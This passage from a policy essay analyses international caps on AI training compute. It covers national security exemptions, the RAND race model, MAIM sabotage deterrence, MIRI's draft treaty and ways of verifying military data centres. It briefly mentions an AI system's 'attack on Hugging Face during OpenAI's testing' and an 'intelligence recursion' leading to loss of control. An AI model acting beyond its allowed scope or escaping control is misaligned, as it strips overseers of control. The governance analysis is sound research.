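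### How long an exempt site would need

A closed site could pass the cap quickly. Assume that it has 100,000 chips, that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run uses 40% of this capacity without interruption. The site then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table gives the time the same site would need to reach some other levels.

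| Level | Operations | Time at the exempt site |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| Illustrative cap | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Grok 4, a model from xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI | nearly 10²⁷ | just over 9 months |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which at the time listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The New York Times, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: AI Loops 101*. The illustrative cap is well below the current frontier, so it would forbid companies to repeat training runs they have already completed. The exempt site, however, could match the largest run in the table in less than ten months.

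The site could be inconspicuous, because it could still pass the cap within a year with about 8,000 chips instead of 100,000. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, December 2025) projects that one Microsoft site will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

An exempt programme could also keep pulling further ahead of everyone else. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a programme that started at the cap would reach ten times the cap after about 17 months.

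The number of operations is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that developers have matched the performance of large models using much less computing. The site could therefore produce a dangerous model sooner than the table suggests, or use 10²⁷ operations on a harmless one.

### Why each state's own restraint would buy less

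The exemption would also change what governments expect of each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, offers a simple model of this. In the model, two countries want to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Without knowing the other's choice, each chooses whether to proceed at a normal pace or to accelerate by taking resources away from safety.

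The country that is first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating can also produce a dangerous system, so if either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which includes the risk of losing control.

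Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, both countries race, even though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, mutual caution is stable, because neither country benefits from accelerating alone. But mutual racing is stable too, because once the rival accelerates, both countries lose *c* anyway, and a cautious country only gives up its chance of being first.

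To put numbers on this, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 0.3 and *c* 40. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 60 | 4 |
| Country accelerates | 36 | 20 |

The best choice depends on the probability *q* that the rival accelerates. Caution is the better choice only if *q* is less than 1 − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 60% with these figures. If *c*, the shared loss, is 20 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 20%.

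A national security exemption raises *q*, because the rival could accelerate at a closed site without breaking the agreement. A government that was 90% sure of its rival's restraint under a full cap might be only 50% sure under a cap with an exemption. With a shared cost of 20, that added doubt is enough to make it use the exemption itself. Its rival can reason the same way, so both may race even though both preferred the cap.

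When countries choose repeatedly, each can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating too in later rounds. As Abraham and colleagues note, this works only if countries can detect when a rival stops cooperating. An exemption for closed sites removes much of that ability.

The model may overstate the problem because in it, one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, so a government facing a determined rival gains no safety from holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more risk than one, in which case holding back would still reduce the risk somewhat.

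### Why a rule against private misuse would survive better

The same exemption would do less harm to an agreement aimed at private misuse, such as one that obliges companies to stop customers from using AI to make biological weapons. Most of that danger comes from the many individuals and groups who might try, and stopping any of them makes everyone safer, even if armies are exempt. The Biological Weapons Convention would still bind the exempt military laboratories.

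If a rival used the exemption, governments would still have little reason to abandon such a rule. The United States gains from keeping American terrorists away from dangerous models even if the Chinese army has one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another essay for RAND, Mazarr suggests that the two countries could coordinate on the threat of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

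A national security exemption would weaken a rule against misuse somewhat, since terrorists might steal a military model that had no safeguards. It would do much more damage to a cap on training, because a single exempt project could cause the loss of control that the cap is meant to prevent.

### Exempting use, exempting development

An army that runs a permitted model does not breach a cap on training, however sensitive the work. It could use a model below the cap to plan logistics, translate intercepted messages or select targets, though other laws might apply to these uses. It could also do small amounts of further training, within whatever limit the agreement set for modifying models.

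So a clause that exempted only the *use* of AI for national security would weaken the cap very little. Governments may not even need such a clause. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order effectively excluded current military uses of AI, because almost no model had reached it at the time. They see this as a serious fault because they are concerned with surveillance and targeting, which do not require enormous models. The same feature is an advantage in a cap meant to prevent loss of control, because the cap can leave most present military uses alone.

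An exemption for *development* permits the activity the cap is supposed to stop. The table compares it with two other exemptions that negotiators might copy.

| Activity | If only security use is exempt | If security development is exempt | If unreleased research is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army runs a model below the cap | Allowed, as it would be anyway | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ministry trains a model above the cap | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed before release |
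| A contractor trains one for the ministry | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed before release |
| A company trains one for its own research | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed before release |

The last column matters because the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both contain exclusions for research. If negotiators copied one of those into a cap on training, it could defeat the cap even without a national security exemption. A company or a defence ministry could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, call the work research and never release the result.

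Such an exclusion makes some sense in a law on products, because a biased recruitment tool harms nobody until an employer uses it. Loss of control can begin earlier, as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing suggests. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion" as a plausible path to losing control. AI systems would carry out AI research by themselves, with each generation designing the next, and a laboratory could go through the whole process without releasing anything.

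### Would states refuse a limit on themselves?

The fifth premise, that governments would also refuse limits meant to prevent loss of control, is most plausible at the frontier, where military advantage is greatest. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents. They add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. A government that thinks this way would give up far more by accepting a cap on AI training than by giving citizens a way to complain about its intelligence agencies.

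But no state gains from a system that it cannot control. The RAND model allows a rough estimate of when this danger outweighs the advantage of racing. In the case most favourable to racing, a country that accelerates alone is certain to win. Even then, caution is the better response to a cautious rival if the shared cost is more than half the difference between winning and losing. If losing control would be ten times as bad as losing the race, accelerating stops being worthwhile once it adds about five percentage points to the risk of losing control.

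The military advantage from advanced AI may also be smaller than Hendrycks and Khoja think. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that AGI would let a country safely attack a nuclear power. A first strike would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons, nobody could test the plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off networks. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that models built for a particular military task do it better than general ones. If so, armies could accept a cap on the largest models without giving up much of what they need.

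These arguments assume that governments judge the risk correctly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. A government may think its engineers can control any system they build, or that the danger is years away. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Officials who depend on those companies for advice may hear too little about the risk.

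A government can also understand the danger and accept it out of fear of a rival. In the RAND model, a government that is sure its rival is racing should race too, however great the shared harm. This is probably the most serious obstacle to a mutual limit. It also means a government's refusal to stop alone is weak evidence about what it would do if its rival verifiably stopped too.

The fifth premise therefore does not follow from the existing exemptions. A government that exempted itself from a mutual cap would risk losing the cap's protection against its rivals' projects, a risk no government took by exempting its army from a human rights treaty. States may still refuse a cap because they want to win or do not trust each other.

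### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could restrain each other without ever agreeing on a limit. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each major power would watch its rivals' most advanced AI projects and threaten to disable any that looked like a bid for dominance or might escape control. A state could start by covertly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres or other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues say this situation may soon exist and deny that they are advocating attacks.

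Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, would have no national security exemption. A secret military project would be the most likely target. MAIM would not need states' consent, so it could restrain a government that refused every treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are feasible because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, companies with lax security and fragile chip supply chains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may even arise by default, but says their stability is very uncertain. Each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it.

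Both conditions are in doubt. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI development. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough that came from better algorithms rather than more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that cost far less than its American competitors.

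*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, questions whether sabotage would stop a project or only slow it down. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

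Mazarr does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side is always close to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat can restrain leaders only if they believe it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. The arrangement could even increase the risk of losing control, if states responded by building AI systems designed to favour their own side and police their rivals.

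Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also don't think the threshold for an attack has to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a training run at a closed military site might leave few signs.

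Their better argument is that deterrence could lead to an agreement. Rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to allow inspections. MIRI's essay proposes moving the threshold to an earlier and more visible stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both approaches would work only if governments let rivals learn something about their military computing, and a national security exemption would allow them to refuse.

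Some critics would rely on resilience instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, because they think belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives the race. Resilience could make a sudden war less likely. But hiding and dispersing data centres would also make them harder for inspectors to find if the two countries later agreed on a cap.

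## How a limit could cover states' own development

Negotiators who wanted a cap on training compute could leave out the exemptions in existing AI rules. Researchers have already drafted treaties that put duties on governments as well as companies. The political proposals of 2026 are less ambitious, and most apply only to companies.

### What the draft treaties require of governments

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under Article IV, each party "agrees to not conduct training runs" above set thresholds, the main one being 10²⁴ operations, and must stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from conducting them. The first duty covers a defence ministry's laboratory, and the second its contractors. Neither has an exception for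 national security.

A party must also report any training run above 10²² operations, including its own, before the run starts, and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so a Chinese inspector could stop the Pentagon from training even a fairly small model. The inspectors may not take any data away.

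Military sites get different treatment only in how inspectors check them. Article VII lets the checks vary with a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", so a secret site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but says somebody would still have to verify what their data centres do. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner must switch them off. A ministry that kept inspectors out would therefore lose the use of its chips, while it would face no penalty under the Council of Europe's convention.

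Governments might still be able to avoid some of the draft's controls. The technical body may authorise "carveouts", even above the cap, for activities that its director considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology. A government could request a carveout for military work. The United States and China could each veto the request, but they could also agree to grant each other military carveouts. Under Article III, the two countries also approve surprise inspections, apparently by consensus, so each may be able to block an inspection of its own sites.

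*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a very similar text, acknowledges limited expertise in international law and expects separate agreements to cover different parts of the plan. This would create a new risk, because a national security exemption in just one agreement, such as the one on tracking chips, could undermine all the others.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how such a treaty might fail. The moratorium would apply based on how powerful a model is, so it would cover a defence ministry's model unless governments added an exemption. Enforcement is a harder problem. If the treaty relied on national regulators, a regulator that answers to the government could hardly shut down that government's own laboratory.

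An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It opens by warning about "a few" AI companies, but it places its duties on states. One clause, quoted in the online discussion *international treaty for global compute caps*, commits each state to negotiate in good faith on "the cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race". This closely follows Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which since 1970 has obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to their arms race. Those powers still have nuclear weapons, so a promise to negotiate is a poor substitute for a limit that binds governments from the start.

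A related policy paper had suggested exempting a joint international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, from the cap. The draft treaty does not mention this exemption. One participant in the discussion called it a very bad idea and argued that if the cap were low enough that exceeding it was certainly safe, countries would want to exceed it for their own projects too. If exceeding it were not certainly safe, the consortium would be in as much danger as anyone else.

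A joint laboratory has one advantage over exempt national ones, because its members could watch each other and would not be racing. MIRI's researchers also see a place for a globally monitored project, but only later, as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States might start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad, whereas their earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (also 2026), put international coordination first. They define "pacing" as controlling when AI above a certain capability is developed within a jurisdiction, which would include development in government laboratories. A national law could bind those laboratories without admitting foreign inspectors, so secrecy would be a weaker excuse for exempting them from such a law than from a treaty.

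Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a three-layer system of international governance that separates extreme risks from questions of sovereignty and access. Drafters could use the same separation to make a limit easier for states to accept. Each state would keep control of its AI in most matters and would share with other states only a limit on the most dangerous development.

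### The political proposals of 2026

In September 2026, after AI company leaders warned of the dangers of their own technology, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Twenty countries, including Canada, asked at the UN that month for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected any regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

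Canada also wants a new international body, a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). It is not clear that the board would have any power over governments' own projects. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body makes recommendations to financial regulators but cannot bind them. A board on the same model would mainly help governments regulate companies.

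*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories recognise that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone, but they do not mention government or military projects. The tools they want, such as ways to verify what a data centre is doing, could work at a government data centre as well as a company's, though the letter would not oblige anyone to use them there.

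Dario Amodei's more specific plan of November 2026 would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

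Parekh describes the framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. A company that trained a model for the Pentagon would presumably still have to comply, because the duties depend on who trains the model, not who ordered it. The framework would therefore cover contractors, which matters a lot if most frontier projects belong to companies, but it would not restrict what a government laboratory could train. Amodei warns that a single company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, and a single ministry's defection would be enough too.

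Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, rather than limiting computing power. A capability limit would be harder to apply to a secret military model, because inspectors can estimate computing power from the number of chips and the hours they run, but would have to test the model itself to measure its capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American official who agreed would have a reason to keep the government's own projects outside any limit. Amodei also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If the hotline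 covered accidents at military laboratories, it would resemble the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which covers reactors on warships.

OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They propose shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that they give governments no role and suggest no means of enforcement. Their limits would bind only the companies that chose to follow them.

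The EU's push for a global agreement faces a different obstacle, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The European Commission could not by itself commit the French army to a cap on training, so France would have to join such an agreement in its own right. The Commission could negotiate limits on companies much more easily. The Paris Call, which France led, does not restrict government projects either.

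Rules that cover only companies may be enough for a while. MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They expected this to change once governments understood what superintelligence could mean for their power. A strict limit on companies would give governments one more reason to build their own facilities.

### Five ways to draft the clause

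The closed military site described earlier, with 100,000 chips, could exceed an illustrative cap of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The table shows how five kinds of clause would affect it.

| Clause | What the site could do | Cost to secrecy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Train up to the cap, under inspection | High | Sites that nobody has found |
| Exemption for military use only | Run permitted models freely, but not train above the cap | Moderate | Permitted models that do AI research |
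| Notified exemption, limited to 1,000 chips | Use 1% of its chips without inspection | Low for those chips, high for the rest | Better training methods |
| Review by cleared staff | Keep foreign inspectors out, but not the reviewers | Moderate | Rivals may distrust the reviewers |
| No exemption, but a right to withdraw | Pass the cap only after leaving the treaty | High until the state leaves | Preparations made before leaving |

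Without an exemption, inspectors would treat a military data centre like a company's. They would need to know how many chips it had and whether anyone was using them for a large training run. They could also learn things the army had good reason to hide, such as how much computing it devoted to code-breaking or when its activity rose before an operation.

An exemption for use would protect most of those secrets. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the army was not training a new model above the cap. This is feasible in principle because, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow limits on those connections. With slow enough cables, the military site's 100,000 chips could run finished models but could not efficiently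 train a frontier model together.

The weakness of this clause is that running a model can also be dangerous. If models below the cap were good enough to do AI research, the site could use them to find better training methods. MIRI's researchers consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable of such research, but AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so the weakness has become more serious since then.

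A notified exemption would work somewhat like the procedure for submarine fuel in nuclear safeguards. The state would tell an international body how many chips it wanted to keep from inspection and for how long. If the limit were 1,000 chips, those chips would need almost eight years to pass the cap:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 250 million seconds, or 7.9 years

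The limit would have to apply to the whole country. If it applied to each site, an army could divide its 100,000 chips among 100 exempt sites and link the sites, or run them in parallel on different parts of the work. The limit would also need to fall over time. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, training a model as capable as one at the cap would take a ninth of the operations, and the 1,000 chips could do it in less than 11 months.

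Another option is to let inspectors with security clearances examine the site and report only whether any training run has passed the cap, so that the army's other secrets stay within a small group. The inspectors would have to monitor the site almost continuously, because an annual visit could come eleven months after a forbidden run had finished.

Reviewers whom both sides trust would be hard to find. American officials with clearances could reassure Congress, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe them. For organisations at high risk of doing forbidden research, MIRI's draft suggests embedding auditors from both the United States and China. Their reports would be more credible, but a Chinese auditor inside an American weapons laboratory would threaten secrecy far more than an American one would.

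### Withdrawal in place of an exemption

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states withdraw on three months' notice, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons give them much the same right. A cap on training could include it too. A government that believed its survival depended on a larger model could then lawfully build one, but only after withdrawing and giving up its rivals' promises to it.

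If the military site had already trained a model up to the cap, it could exceed the cap on the first day after withdrawal, but its rivals would have had three months' warning. Under an exemption, the same site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in those three months, three times the cap, and its rivals might never find out. Because training is so fast, negotiators might want a notice period of a year.

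North Korea shows how a state can abuse the right to withdraw. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Other governments then had more than three years to respond before North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, but they failed to stop the programme.

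Under a cap on training, a state could similarly prepare by collecting chips lawfully and then leaving the treaty with them. The MIRI draft has several rules to prevent this. Only parties may own or operate large numbers of AI chips, so a state that left would lose its right to them and its access to new ones. The draft would also let the United States and China jointly limit how many chips the world produces each year, partly to stop a country from stockpiling them before it withdrew. It is even stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build up an industry and leave with the capacity to produce chips for years.

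The best combination of these clauses is probably a limit that covers all development above the cap, does not restrict military use, allows less intrusive checks at secret sites and includes a right to withdraw on long notice. The treaty could add a small notified exemption if governments would not otherwise join, provided that the exempt chips could not pass the cap before the next treaty review.

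### Checking a military site

Verification requires finding the sites and establishing what happens inside them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, data centres with more than 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The chips in the example are roughly as powerful as an H100. Intelligence services can probably also find sites with about 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

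A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to pass a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which gives intelligence services some time to find it. A lower cap is safer but harder to verify. A hidden site with only 1,000 chips could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. This is one reason MIRI's researchers want every group of more than 16 such chips to be in a declared facility.

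Once inspectors know where a military site is, they can get clues about what its chips are doing from its power use, heat and network traffic, without going in. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stationed outside former missile factories could weigh vehicles that left, and X-ray some of them, but had no right to enter the factories. MIRI's researchers doubt that monitoring from outside would be enough for a data centre. They expect that inspectors would also need some combination of cameras, visits and devices on the chips.

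Devices on the chips could eventually reveal whether a large training run was taking place without exposing what the model was for, but they are not ready. The draft cites a 2024 estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and it reports no known significant progress since. Less secure versions could be available within months, but an army would have the motive and the skill to tamper with them. Until better devices exist, a government would have to let people into its secret sites or switch off the chips there. This supports Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's view that checking a limit on AI would be very intrusive.

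### If states refuse or cheat

Governments may refuse any cap that covers their own laboratories. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. An exemption might persuade the United States and China to sign, and a cap on companies alone would still reduce the risk. In the earlier example with 20 projects, a cap that exempted only governments' own laboratories reduced the chance of a serious loss of control from 64% to 19%.

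But an exemption would hide which governments were prepared to stop. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 70% of unwilling states would reject a mutual and verified cap on military development, and that 20% of willing states would reject it because they disliked some of its terms. A refusal would then raise the probability that a state is unwilling from 50% to 78%, whereas an exemption in a civil AI law raised it only to 54%. Other governments could respond by denying chips to the state that refused, asking which terms it objected to, or delaying restraints on their own programmes. If the state had signed with an exemption, they might have restrained their programmes while it continued its own.

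Some states would sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. MIRI's researchers count secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to their draft agreement. Removing the exemption would not prevent cheating, but would make it easier to prove. If 200,000 chips were missing, a government could no longer account for them by saying they were at exempt defence sites. Under Article II of the draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so other governments would not have to prove what the model was for.

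A state can also block a treaty by openly refusing to join it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States, have not. A cap on AI training could be blocked in the same way if every state with advanced AI had to ratify it, but a cap without the United States and China would achieve little.

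MIRI's draft therefore includes a plan to reach the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. At an early stage, governments could declare only how many advanced chips their armed forces have. This would reveal much less than an inspection and would not stop any training, so a government would have few innocent reasons to refuse.
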